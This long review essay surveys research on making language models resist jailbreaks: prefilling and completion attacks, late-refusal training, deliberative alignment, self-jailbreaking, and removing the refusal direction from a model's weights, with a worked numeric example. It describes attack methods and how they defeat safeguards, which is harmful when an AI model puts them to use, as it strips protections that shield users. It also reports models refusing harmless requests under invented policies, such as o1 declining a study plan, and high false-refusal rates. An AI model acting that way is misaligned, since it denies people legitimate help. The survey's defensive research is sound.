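A recovery example contains one turn from harm to refusal, at one randomly chosen point. Yuan and colleagues kept such examples and added a second training signal, which asks for the word "sorry" after every token of the harmful answer. In the notation above, they minimise

−log π(r | x, h<k) − Σₜ log π("sorry" | x, h<t)

where h<t is the harmful answer up to position t and the sum runs over all positions. They call the method decoupled refusal training, because it separates refusing from the start of the answer. The training never rewards the model for writing the harmful text itself.

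They trained Llama-3-70B with each part alone and with both, and had people judge the replies. The table shows two of their six attacks. The completion attack removes the chat formatting so the model treats the request as text to continue, which resembles prefilling. The code attack hides the request in a programming task, where the harm becomes apparent only partway through the answer.

| Training | Completion attack | Code attack |
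|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 95% | 86% |
| With refusals after a harmful opening | 25% | 88% |
| With "sorry" at every position | 5% | 28% |
| With both | 4% | 21.5% |

Training on one bare word protected the model better than training on complete refusals written by GPT-3.5. This shows that a model can learn to refuse partway through an answer without learning to give a reason. It doesn't show that terse refusals are better, because the word appeared at every position in training and the complete refusal only once per example. When the team instead trained on the same safe and harmful answers with a standard preference method, the code attack worked as well as before, so exposure to harmful answers alone was not enough to stop it.

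The model rarely had much to retract. Its results hardly changed under a stricter count in which any harmful step was a failure, so it usually refused before giving one. It also resisted attacks that began its answer with an apology followed by a promise to answer anyway.

However, false refusals on XSTest rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 XSTest questions to the training data lowered that rate to 18.0% but raised average attack success from 8.8% to 13.2%. The test used the remaining XSTest questions, which closely resemble those in the training data, so the improvement on unfamiliar harmless questions could be much smaller.

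### Stopping without a word

The closest thing to a silent refusal in this literature comes from diffusion language models. These models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order, so an attacker can supply text at the beginning, middle or end of the answer. *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found that safety training is shallow in these models too, and mostly influences the earliest steps.

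The method blanks out random words in harmful answers and trains the model to fill every blank with the end-of-text token, the marker that normally ends a reply. For safe answers, including safe replies to harmful requests, the model learns to restore the original words. If an answer turns harmful partway, the model stops, and the user sees whatever text came before, with no refusal statement or explanation.

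Jeung and colleagues tried this on three models. The table compares it with fine-tuning on ordinary refusals to harmful requests from the same source. In the template attack, harmful text surrounds the blanks the model has to fill.

| Model | Attack | Original | Ordinary refusals | End-of-text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Prefilling | 69.6% | 65.8% | 1.9% |
| LLaDA | Template | 82.9% | 79.6% | 1.3% |
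| LLaDA-1.5 | Prefilling | 67.7% | 66.0% | 3.8% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | Template | 82.7% | 80.6% | 3.5% |
| Dream | Prefilling | 64.0% | 34.4% | 0.0% |
| Dream | Template | 84.4% | 85.4% | 0.0% |

The two kinds of training differ in both wording and position, so the table alone doesn't show which one matters. To help separate the two effects, the team ran a smaller experiment that replaced the end-of-text token with other signals, including the common word "the", the rarer word "claim" and a symbol the model had never seen. The template attack then succeeded 1.9% to 3.1% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the end-of-text token. A meaningless word at every position protected the model almost as well as the end-of-text token. The choice of signal had a bigger effect on general knowledge. Accuracy on the MMLU test was 63.2% with the end-of-text token and 55.3% to 60.5% with the others.

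How often the end-of-text models refused harmless requests depended on the test. They answered all of XSTest's harmless questions. On 70 long harmless prompts that sound harmful, LLaDA's compliance fell from 55.7% to 47.1% and Dream's from 14.3% to 12.9%, while LLaDA-1.5's rose from 45.7% to 54.3%. With so few prompts, these differences are hard to interpret. None of these studies tried the same training on a model that writes from left to right, so the result may not carry over to most chatbots.

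### Late refusals as examples in the prompt

The clearest comparison of early and late refusals involves no training. In *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) placed a few example exchanges in the prompt before the harmful request. In one version, the example answers refuse immediately with "No, I can not answer". In the other, they begin agreeably, then decline after the word "however". Neither version gives a reason, so the main difference is where the refusal comes.

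The table shows attack success on AdvBench with six supplied tokens, as scored by a model judge.

| Model | No examples | Refusal at the start | Refusal after an agreeable opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 86.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 17.7% | 21.3% | 2.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 92.5% | 93.7% | 15.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.4% | 93.3% | 84.8% |

Early refusals helped Falcon a good deal but didn't help the other three models. Late refusals helped three of the four models substantially. Increasing the number of examples from 2 to 16 improved late refusals further but made little difference to early refusals.

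Training on late-refusal examples left Mistral vulnerable to longer openings. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time with two supplied tokens, 25% with four, 85% with six and 89% with eight. The model may have learned to start refusing at roughly the point where the examples did, and the longer openings went past that point. Varying that point across the examples lowered the six-token figure to 63%, which fits this explanation.

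The defence had other weaknesses. On the broader SORRY-Bench requests, attack success on Vicuna-7B was 69% with late-refusal examples and 68% without any examples. When Xue and colleagues combined prefilling with other jailbreaks, success against the defended Vicuna-7B rose from 10% to between 72% and 78%. The examples also made most of the models refuse many more harmless questions, and using a larger model did not reduce this problem. The "no free lunch" of the title refers to this trade-off.

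### The model still represents the request as harmful

A model that complies under a prefilling attack might no longer represent the request as harmful, or it might represent the harm and comply anyway. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested this on four small chat models from three families. The study trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones at the last token of the prompt. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, supplying a short agreeable opening cut refusals from 100% to 3%. The probe's average harm score was 0.975 for requests the model now fulfilled, 0.966 for requests it had refused, and 0.055 for harmless ones.

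Part of this result is true by construction, as Kwon points out, because the model processes the prompt before the supplied words, which therefore can't change what it computed from the prompt. The result is still informative because it shows that a strong internal signal of harm wasn't enough to produce a refusal. Kwon found the same pattern in a 7-billion- and a 14-billion-parameter model, though the attack was less effective on them, and 24% and 15% of their refusals held, respectively.

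He then looked for where in the response the refusal fails. Adding the model's internal direction for harm back into its activations across the whole response brought the refusal rate back up to 41%. Adding it only in the first half, which covered the supplied words and about seven more tokens, gave 42%. Adding it only in the second half gave 6%, even at double strength. Whether the model refuses seems to depend on a short stretch at the start of the answer, which agrees with Qi and colleagues but extends the critical stretch beyond the first token.

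Another experiment suggests that the attack relies on ordinary text continuation. Kwon stopped the early part of the answer from attending to the supplied words, so the model could no longer draw on them directly while writing. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% when he removed the same amount of attention to other words. When he did the same to the base version of the model, which has no safety training, harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, and the control again made no difference. In both versions, the supplied words kept the answer going in the direction they had set. Safety training mainly affected what happened once that influence weakened, when the chat model tended to refuse.

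Most of these experiments used one very small model, and Kwon detected refusals by matching phrases. But two other groups, using different methods, also found that the harm signal outlasts the refusal. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) tracked a model's activations token by token through the supplied text. They defined a refusal signal using words such as "sorry", "cannot" and "unable", and a harm signal using words such as "illegal", "harmful" and "dangerous". Both signals weakened as the supplied text grew. By the end, the refusal signal had dropped to its level in harmless conversations, but the harm signal was still stronger than in those conversations.

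Zhang and colleagues built a defence, Any-Depth Alignment, on a similar observation. A fixed marker precedes every answer from a chat model, and safety training makes the model refuse right after it. The defence inserts this marker again at regular intervals while the model writes. In the "rethinking" version, the model then writes up to 20 tokens separately from its answer. If they contain a refusal, the system shows the refusal and stops. Otherwise, it discards them and continues the answer. The other version generates no extra text and instead applies a linear probe to the activations at the marker.

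If a model can refuse only at the start of an answer, the rethinking version in effect gives it a new start every so often. When the attacker supplied the first 500 tokens, the rethinking version raised Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate from about 1% or less to between 79% and 94%. The probe version raised it to between 99.7% and 100%. Neither version changes the model's weights or the style of its refusals.

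Studies disagree on the false refusal rates. Zhang and colleagues measured false refusal rates on XSTest of 6.2% for the rethinking version on Gemma-2-9B and 0.4% for the probe. Yang, Zhao and Li retested both on newer models and compared them with their own defence, J-Anchor, which measures the harm and refusal signals before the supplied text begins and restores the refusal signal whenever it falls too low. Each cell below gives the attack success rate on StrongREJECT requests with 500 supplied tokens, followed by the false refusal rate on XSTest.

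| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% / 7.6% | 92.3% / 12.0% | 91.7% / 6.0% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, rethinking | 6.4% / 40.8% | 0.3% / 37.6% | 0.0% / 48.0% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 0.3% / 8.4% | 8.9% / 60.4% | 1.3% / 40.8% |
| J-Anchor | 0.3% / 7.6% | 0.0% / 16.0% | 0.0% / 6.4% |

Any-Depth Alignment still stopped most attacks, but its false refusal rate was much higher than in the original tests, except for the probe on Llama. Some of the difference may come from how refusals were counted. Zhang and colleagues' 6.2% is lower than the 14.0% they report for Gemma-2-9B with no defence, so they seem to have counted only refusals triggered by their own checks, while Yang, Zhao and Li counted every refusal in the final reply. Yang, Zhao and Li were also testing a competitor to their own method, J-Anchor. J-Anchor did less well on a fourth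 model, Qwen3-8B, where 11.5% of the long-opening attacks still succeeded.

These running-time defences all work only if a company runs the model on its own servers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave them out, so training is the more relevant remedy for the models most exposed to prefilling.

### The missing test of the rationale

None of these prefilling studies varied the rationale while keeping the refusal in the same position. Qi and colleagues changed where refusals appear in the training data, Xue and colleagues changed where they appear in the examples, and Yuan and colleagues mainly changed how many positions the refusals cover. Jeung and colleagues varied the content at fixed positions but compared single tokens, none of which gives a reason. Kim and Kim varied the rationale but didn't test prefilling.

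A rationale may make little difference. The models in Kwon's study already represented the request as harmful, so training them on why it is harmful might teach them nothing new. If the rationale follows an opening refusal, an attacker who replaces that opening also keeps the model from reaching the rationale. Even Kim and Kim's rationale-only training puts the rationale at the start of the answer, never after a harmful beginning.

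The J-Anchor measurements offer some support for the opposite view. The words behind the fading signal are typical of refusal statements, while those behind the more durable signal are typical of rationales. A model that learned to stop by naming the harm might therefore have a stronger cue to refuse late in an answer. A rationale might also keep a late refusal from turning back into compliance. Even with a refusal opening, Qi and colleagues' base models gave harmful replies 1% to 16% of the time, and the longest opening they tried led to the fewest on both models. Nobody has tested either idea with rationales themselves.

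The experiment would be a small extension of existing work. A team could repeat recovery training with the same harmful openings, cut at the same points, and follow them with a refusal statement, a rationale, or both. They would need to control for length, which Kim and Kim's study did not do, and use a judge that counts a rationale as a refusal. Until someone runs this experiment, developers worried about prefilling have good evidence for training late refusals, but no evidence that one style of refusal works better than another.

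## Does reasoning before refusing make a model harder to jailbreak?

Training a model to reason about a request before answering usually makes it harder to jailbreak. But in the study that best separates the effect of reasoning from that of refusal training, most of the improvement comes from ordinary refusal training on the same requests. Reasoning also causes some failures, in which some models identify a request as harmful but then generate a justification for fulfilling it.

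### How deliberative alignment works

The best-known method comes from OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), by Melody Guan and colleagues. Developers had long used written safety policies to decide which replies to reward, but never showed them to the model. The model had to work out the rules from examples and apply them without reasoning first. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the policies and trains it to reason about them before answering.

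The developers start with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, with no safety data. They collect prompts and label each one with a safety category. For each prompt, they put the policy text for its category in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before the user's message. The model then writes its reasoning and a reply. Because the policy is in its prompt, the model tends to cite the relevant rules. A second model, which also has the policies, scores the results, and the developers discard those that score poorly.

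Next, they delete the policy text and fine-tune the model on what remains. This supervised stage minimises

−log π(c, r | x) = −log π(c | x) − log π(r | x, c)

where π is again the model's probability. The policy s shaped the reasoning, but it no longer appears in the prompt, so the model can reproduce the reasoning only by learning what the policy says. The first term on the right trains it to recall and apply the policy, and the second trains it to give the reply that follows. Ordinary refusal training has only −log π(r | x).

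Deleting the policy also has practical benefits. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) point out in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* that a prompt containing every policy would be long and slow to process, and that the model might still overlook the rule it needed.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers more prompts, a reward model with access to the policies scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody writes example reasoning or replies by hand in any stage.

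Guan and colleagues also tested what each stage contributes. According to their introduction, reproduced in the Chinese commentary *LLMs之o3*, the supervised stage gives the model a strong starting habit, and the reinforcement stage refines its safety reasoning.

None of this training requires the model to explain its refusals to the user. In OpenAI's main example, a user writes in a simple cipher to disguise a request for help evading the police. The model decodes the message, identifies the trick and works through the policy at length, but its visible reply is "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that." OpenAI says this reply follows its style guidelines for hard refusals, so the brevity is intentional. Any robustness gained from deliberative alignment is therefore not evidence that giving users reasoned refusals makes a model more robust.

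### Results for o1

The first full model trained this way was o1, released in December 2024. The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) compares it with GPT-4o, which answers without a separate reasoning stage. An automatic grader checked both models' replies against OpenAI's policies.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, standard requests | 1% | 0% |
| Unsafe replies, harder requests | 28.7% | 8% |
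| Unsafe replies, toxic real conversations | 5.5% | 2% |
| False refusals, standard set | 9% | 7% |
| False refusals, XSTest | 7.6% | 6% |
| Unsafe replies, text with images | 1% | 4% |
| False refusals, text with images | 52% | 4% |

On text alone, o1 was safer and also refused slightly fewer harmless requests. With images, it was slightly less safe but refused far fewer harmless requests.

OpenAI also tested both models on four collections of jailbreaks and reports that o1 did much better, especially on StrongREJECT. For each request, the StrongREJECT score measures how safe the model's replies are to the 10% of jailbreak techniques that work best against it. OpenAI also reports that o1 achieved a better trade-off between resisting StrongREJECT jailbreaks and avoiding false refusals on XSTest than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did.

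These comparisons can't isolate the effect of safety reasoning, because o1 differs from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training. The choice of attacks may also make o1 look more robust than it is. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, points out that people had essentially designed these jailbreaks against models that don't deliberate, and that attackers would develop new ones aimed at o1's reasoning.

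Reasoning can also cause a false refusal. OpenAI ran a monitor over 102,443 replies from o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, and it flagged 91 in which the model had withheld information because of a policy it had made up. In a similar case, a user asked o1 for help with a study plan for a university application. The model compared this to doping, decided it shouldn't write the plan, and replied "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". The terse refusal hid the mistake from the user, who might have corrected it if the model had given its reason.

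For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the supervised and reinforcement learning stages but trained the model to help as fully as it safely could. It reports that the model became more helpful and its mistakes less severe.

### Reasoning against ordinary refusal training

*Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest comparison with ordinary refusal training. Its method, Safety Chain-of-Thought, trains ordinary chat models to begin every answer with a short analysis. The model summarises what the user wants, states whether the request falls into any of eight harmful categories and why, and then refuses or answers.

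This analysis is part of the reply, so the user sees the rationale and then the refusal unless the developer hides the analysis. The method therefore combines reasoning before refusing with a visible explanation.

The team started with 4,994 harmful requests and used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite them in slang, in dialect and with persuasive framing. They added harmless questions with the same kind of analysis, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both already instruction-tuned. They then retrained each model without the analysis, leaving ordinary refusals to the same varied requests, and again with the analysis but without the rewritten requests. Averaging their results over 26 attacks gives these attack success rates:

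| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.0% | 12.2% |
| Ordinary refusals, varied requests | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| Analysis first, original requests only | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| Analysis first, varied requests | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Training on ordinary refusals lowered the attack success rate by 38 points on Mistral and about 8 on Llama. Adding the analysis lowered it by another 6 points on Mistral and about 4 on Llama. Most of the protection therefore came from more refusal training, with or without reasoning. But the analysis also stopped at least three quarters of the attacks that still worked after ordinary refusal training, which is a large gain for a developer who has already done that training.

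The analysis helped most when the request was in an unfamiliar form. After ordinary refusal training, Llama gave harmful replies to 25% of requests translated into Malayalam and 23% of those in Tamil. With the analysis, the rates were 3% and 2%. This may be because the summary step makes the model restate the request plainly before judging it.

On Mistral, much of the difference comes from a single attack, which adds a computer-optimised string to the request. It succeeded 88% of the time after ordinary refusal training and 38% of the time with the analysis. Without that attack, the average success rates on Mistral are 4.8% and 0.4%.

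Adding safety instructions to the prompt also worked surprisingly well. On the 23 attacks that don't involve automated search, three different wordings each cut the average success rate against the untrained Mistral from 41% to between 4% and 6%. Ordinary refusal training achieved about the same, at 4.5%, but training on the analysis reached 0.5%.

Like Kim and Kim's work on rationales, the study does not control for length. The team also measured usefulness with school arithmetic and general-knowledge questions, few of which a cautious model would be likely to refuse. The tests did detect the most extreme over-refusal, which occurred when the team left out the harmless training examples. Both models then scored zero on both tests and almost never complied with an attack, apparently because they had learned to refuse everything.

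*R1-ACT* (2025) made a similar comparison on models that already reason. Training on plain refusals greatly improved safety but substantially reduced reasoning ability. Adding a short reasoning structure to the same training preserved both, but the model refused too many harmless requests. Including just 100 harmless examples fixed most of this over-refusal. For reasoning models, the main advantage of safety reasoning over plain refusals may therefore be that it does less damage to the model's other abilities.

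### A verdict after every step

Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-to-Defend*, trained six chat models on reasoning written by a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each reasoning step ends with a tag that marks it as safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking. Because the model tags each step as it reasons, it can abandon a line of reasoning that has turned harmful.

To make the tags more reliable, the team added a second training signal,

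−log σ(log P(t⁺) − log P(t⁻))

where t⁺ is the correct tag for a step, t⁻ is the opposite tag, P is the model's probability for each, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the model clearly prefers the correct tag.

The average success rate of three attacks across six models fell from 61% to 5% on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The team also retrained four of the models with parts of the method removed, and the results, averaged over the same attacks, show how much each part adds.

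| Training | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| Reasoning without tags | 22% |
| Reasoning with tags | 15% |
| Reasoning with tags and the second signal | 7% |

Training on reasoning without tags greatly reduced jailbreak success on average, but not for every model. On Vicuna-7B, it lowered the success rate of hand-written jailbreaks only from 92% to 82%, while the full method lowered it to 37%. Weaker models may need to state a verdict explicitly, because they can discuss the dangers of a request and still comply.

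The teacher's results support this. DeepSeek-R1 had attack success rates of 17% to 28% on the three attacks, higher than those of most of the smaller models it had taught. When it wrote the training examples, it had instructions to keep safety in mind, and a separate safety classifier helped tag its steps. Practice at reasoning about safety evidently mattered more than the ability to reason.

Zhu and colleagues compared their method with prompt filters and similar defences but not with ordinary refusal training, so their results don't show whether the models needed the reasoning or just more examples of refusing. They conclude that the method doesn't cause over-refusal, but their XSTest results are mixed. The Llama and Vicuna models refused more harmless questions after training, while the largest Qwen model fully answered 4.8 percentage points more of them.

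The method also depends on hiding the steps tagged as unsafe, since they may contain harmful material and an attacker could learn from them. In the team's published example, the visible refusal gives a reason and suggests where to find help. OpenAI's o1 reasons privately, then refuses in a single sentence. The same kind of training can evidently support both reasoned and terse refusals.

### A short safety opening or full deliberation

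Long deliberation may not be necessary. SafePATH trains a model to begin its reasoning about a harmful request with a short, fixed phrase about putting safety first, and leaves the rest of the reasoning untrained. STAR-1, a safety dataset, is closer to OpenAI's approach. Its developers wrote safety policies, generated reasoning that applies them to requests from existing safety datasets, and used GPT-4o to select the best examples. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the dataset as combining detailed reasoning with clear refusals.

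*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) compared terse and reasoned refusals on the same small model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The attack splits a harmful goal into fragments that each look incomplete and ends with a neutral question, so the model has to put the goal together before it can recognise it. A judge rated each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning the reply fulfilled the goal, counted as unsafe.

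| Model | Unsafe, goal stated openly | Unsafe, goal in fragments | False refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28% | 66% | 1.6% |
| SafePATH | 0% | 18% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 0% | 45% | 36.4% |

Both methods stopped every openly stated request, so a standard test would rate them equally safe. On fragments, the short opening did far better than full deliberation. One possible explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that a reminder to consider safety might stay useful whatever the goal turns out to be, whereas policy-based examples may mostly teach the model to assess the request as worded.

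SafePATH's advantage probably doesn't come just from refusing more readily. It wrongly refused only 12 more of the 250 harmless questions than STAR-1 did, a difference that could easily be chance. But both methods turned a model that almost never refused harmless questions into one that refused more than a third of them. Few developers would accept that rate, and this test doesn't show how well either method would handle fragments if its false refusals were corrected first.

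The two methods also use different training data, and this comparison covers a single 7-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't show that short reasoning is generally better. But it is evidence that more elaborate safety reasoning in the training data doesn't necessarily produce a safer model. The 2025 survey mentions another study in which simple reasoning gave comparable safety.

### Rules, cases and rewards

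The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) argues that detailed rules make a model rigid. In its example, an instructor wants students to attack a simple website they host themselves. A model that follows a rule against helping with any cyberattack would refuse, though the request is harmless in that setting.

The study compared long, explicit safety codes with short codes illustrated by cases. Citing the long codes made models safer only some of the time and consistently made them less helpful. Training on cases with short codes made safety carry over better to new situations, with fewer false refusals. These results challenge the policy-citing part of deliberative alignment but not reasoning before refusing, since the case-based models also reason first.

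The training method matters too. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) found that supervised training on long safety reasoning improved safety inconsistently and made models worse at reasoning, and it proposes reinforcement learning instead. Many open methods copy only the supervised stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, for example, selects replies whose reasoning follows written guidelines, then trains the model on them without the guidelines in the prompt. If Jia and colleagues are right, results from such methods may understate what OpenAI's full procedure can do.

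### More time to reason

A developer can also make an already trained model reason for longer. Fu and colleagues tested this by running their fragment attack on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has low, medium and high reasoning settings. With only the fragments in the prompt, the share of safe replies rose from 72% on low to 91% on medium and 92% on high. When they scattered the fragments through 64,000 tokens of unrelated text, the share rose from 12% to 40% to 63% across the same settings.

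More reasoning clearly helped, most of all where the goal was hardest to find. But even at the highest setting, more than a third of the replies to the long prompts were unsafe. Other work from 2025 found attacks that extra reasoning effort did not stop.

The models could usually work out what the fragments meant. When the team hid harmless goals the same way, the smaller gpt-oss-20b reconstructed at least 95% of them at every text length. The team then read that model's reasoning on the harmful versions and sorted the failures into two types.

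| Reasoning effort | Safe | Did not recognise the harm | Warned but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

When reasoning effort rose from low to high, failures to recognise harm fell by more than four fifths, while cases where the model recognised the harm and complied anyway fell by only half. Extra reasoning seems to help a model notice harm more than it helps the model refuse once it has noticed. Fu and colleagues caution that better recognition may not be the only reason for the safer replies, since they observed the reasoning without intervening in it.

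### Models that argue themselves into complying

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studies models that recognise harm and then find reasons to ignore it. Asked to plan the theft of customers' card details, a model may decide, with no evidence in the request, that the user is probably a security professional testing a shop's defences. Other models assume that the question is hypothetical or for a story, or speculate about legal exceptions. The models come up with these excuses themselves, without a user supplying them in a jailbreak prompt.

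Models can become more likely to give harmful replies after training that has nothing to do with safety. Yong and Bach tested models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters that developers had trained to reason about mathematics, science or code. They gave each model 313 plainly harmful StrongREJECT requests, without any jailbreak, and let it reason for 500 tokens. The share of harmful replies rose from under 5% before the reasoning training to between 60% and 95% afterwards.

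Yong and Bach set a low threshold for harm, 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the figures include some mild cases. They used the same threshold before and after, so the change is still striking. One of the models, s1.1, had trained on only 1,000 reasoning examples, and Yong and Bach found none of the typical excuses in those examples.

GPT-5 checked the reasoning for sentences that justified complying instead of refusing. On 250 examples the researchers had labelled by hand, 93.9% of its flags were correct, and it found 93.0% of the real cases. Such sentences appeared in 20% to 60% of the harmful replies, depending on the model. In more than 85% of these cases, the reasoning also identified the request as harmful or illegal. When asked directly whether the requests were safe, the models classified 95% to 99% of them correctly.

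These models could still identify the request as harmful, as could the models in Kwon's prefilling experiments, although here no attacker had written any part of the answer.

The proposed repair adds as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to s1.1's training. The resulting model refused more than 95% of requests on safety benchmarks and kept its reasoning ability. The examples seem to have led the model to apply knowledge it already had, which fits SafePATH's success with a short opening.

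### Where the refusal is lost

A model could in principle decide whether to refuse before it starts reasoning, at some point during it, or only when it begins the answer. Yong and Bach's measurements suggest that the first two both matter. They prompted the original Qwen model to be more or less willing to comply and compared its internal activations to find a direction for compliance. They found a second direction for how harmful the model perceives a request to be. They then measured how strongly each was present in s1.1 with

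⟨h, v⟩ / ‖V‖

where h is the model's activation at a chosen token, v is the direction for that layer, and ‖V‖ is the combined size of the directions in all layers, which makes the layers comparable.

At the last token of a harmful request, before s1.1 had written any reasoning, its compliance score was already strongly positive. The Qwen model it was trained from had a strongly negative score at the same point. So the reasoning training had made the model more inclined to comply even before it began reasoning. This also helps explain why many harmful replies contained no excuse, since a model already inclined to comply may do so without first generating one.

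The reasoning then moved the model further toward compliance. In one example, a request for a website promoting white supremacy, the model rightly raised ethical concerns early on. Each later excuse tended to make it see the request as less harmful and become more inclined to comply, with some movement back and forth, until late in its reasoning it began planning the site.

To check whether perceived harmfulness affects the outcome, Yong and Bach strengthened the direction that represents it right after an excuse. This could bring the refusal back, so the model had not yet committed to complying. Yang, Meier and colleagues overturned about half of a model's refusals by swapping in compliant reasoning, which also supports the conclusion that the decision can still change during reasoning.

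Together, these results show that the end of the reasoning is a vulnerable point. A model can state that a request is harmful, even plan to refuse, and still comply if a later sentence gives a reason to do so. Training only on well-behaved reasoning may leave this weakness in place, because the examples contain no excuses for the model to learn to reject. The rethinking tags in *Reasoning-to-Defend* are one way to train this, but nobody has tested whether they prevent self-jailbreaking.

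### Unsafe behaviour from before the training

Safety reasoning may also fail because the model reverts to its earlier behaviour. Pathmanathan and Huang used seven reasoning models as teachers and trained six smaller chat models on each teacher's policy-based reasoning, for 42 combinations. Larger or safer teachers did not reliably produce safer students, but weak teachers reliably reduced their students' general ability, and the smallest teacher cut a 14-billion-parameter student's scores by about half.

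The student models were also inconsistent. The researchers sampled eight replies to each harmful request. For many requests where a single reply had been unsafe, they found that more than half of the eight were safe. This inconsistency helps an attacker who can repeat a request until a reply is unsafe.

Pathmanathan and Huang then compared each student with the chat model it had been before the training. Unsafe replies were closer to what the earlier model would have written, word by word. The difference was clearer in the internal activations, which they compared using

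similarity = (h_new · h_old) / (‖h_new‖ ‖h_old‖)

Here h_new and h_old are the two models' activations at the last token of the same reply. The value is 1 when the activations point in the same direction. It tended to be higher for unsafe replies, even those containing policy-style reasoning, which means the new model's activations had changed less from the old model's. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the old behaviour caused the unsafe replies.

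It is still strong enough to be useful. Their repair generates eight replies and shows the user the one least similar to the old model. Using the same middle layer for every model, this reduced attack success by an average of 28% on the DAN jailbreaks, 31% on WildJailbreak and 35% on StrongREJECT. For models given an additional reinforcement learning stage, the reductions were 22%, 35% and 48%, so that stage had not removed the problem.

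The student models were often most confident when they were wrong, and choosing the reply they were most certain of instead increased attack success by 46% to 87%.

The repair takes about eight times the computation because it generates eight replies. Choosing among them lowered scores by 7.6% on school arithmetic and 11.4% on general knowledge, more than the "minimal" loss the paper's abstract describes. The repair also requires access to both models' activations and, like the running-time defences against prefilling, does not protect a model that an attacker has downloaded.

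## Are terse refusals easier to remove from inside the model?

Models trained to give long, explained refusals keep most of those refusals under directional ablation, while ordinary chat models lose most of theirs. But the study that found this doesn't show that the explanations caused the difference. Other defences have achieved similar protection without lengthening refusals, by training the model to refuse in more than one way.

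### How the refusal direction works

At each layer, a model turns every token into a list of thousands of numbers, its activation, which we can treat as a point in space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared these points for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For a given layer and token position, the refusal direction is

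r = μ − ν

where μ is the average activation on the harmful instructions and ν is the average on the harmless ones. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, which has length 1. Each layer and position gives a different candidate. The team kept the one that best suppressed refusals when removed and induced them when added, with little effect on other behaviour.

Directional ablation is a projection. It subtracts the part of an activation x that lies along r̂:

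x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the harmful and harmless averages were (4, 5) and (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average extends 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 along this direction, and the harmless one extends 1.4. Ablation gives

(4, 5) − 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12)

(1, 1) − 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12)

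The two averages are now the same point. If the later layers trigger a refusal whenever the component along r̂ exceeds 4, the model would refuse the average harmful request before ablation and answer it afterwards.

Applying the same projection to the model's weights makes the change permanent, without further training or examples of harmful answers. On the HarmBench requests, this edit raised the attack success rate on Qwen 7B from 7% to 79%. On Llama-2 7B, the rate reached 23% with the model's standard system prompt and 80% without it. The higher figure is the relevant one for open-weight models, because whoever runs the model chooses the system prompt.

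When the team added the direction instead, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The researchers induced this refusal, so the stated danger can't have caused it. A model can evidently produce a rationale for a refusal that has no good reason behind it.

The refusal direction also matters for models that attackers cannot edit. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* found that six kinds of prompt-based jailbreak all weakened activation along it by up to 83%. In one experiment, a jailbreak that scrambles the request succeeded 82% of the time against a version of Gemma-2-9B. Restoring the refusal direction while the model wrote its answer cut the success rate to zero, while adding a random direction of the same size left it at 80%.

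### When refusal survives the loss of one direction

A refusal signal can survive ablation if different requests trigger refusal in different ways that their average doesn't capture. It doesn't survive just because it involves many numbers. In the example above, the signal used both numbers, and a single projection removed all of it.

Suppose instead that a model refuses whenever either number is above 2. Requests about fraud produce (6, 0), requests about violence produce (0, 6), and harmless requests produce (0, 0). If the two harmful kinds are equally common, their average is (3, 3), so r̂ is about (0.71, 0.71). Ablation turns (6, 0) into (3, −3) and (0, 6) into (−3, 3). The harmful and harmless averages again coincide at (0, 0), but every harmful request still has one number above 2, so the model still refuses them all.

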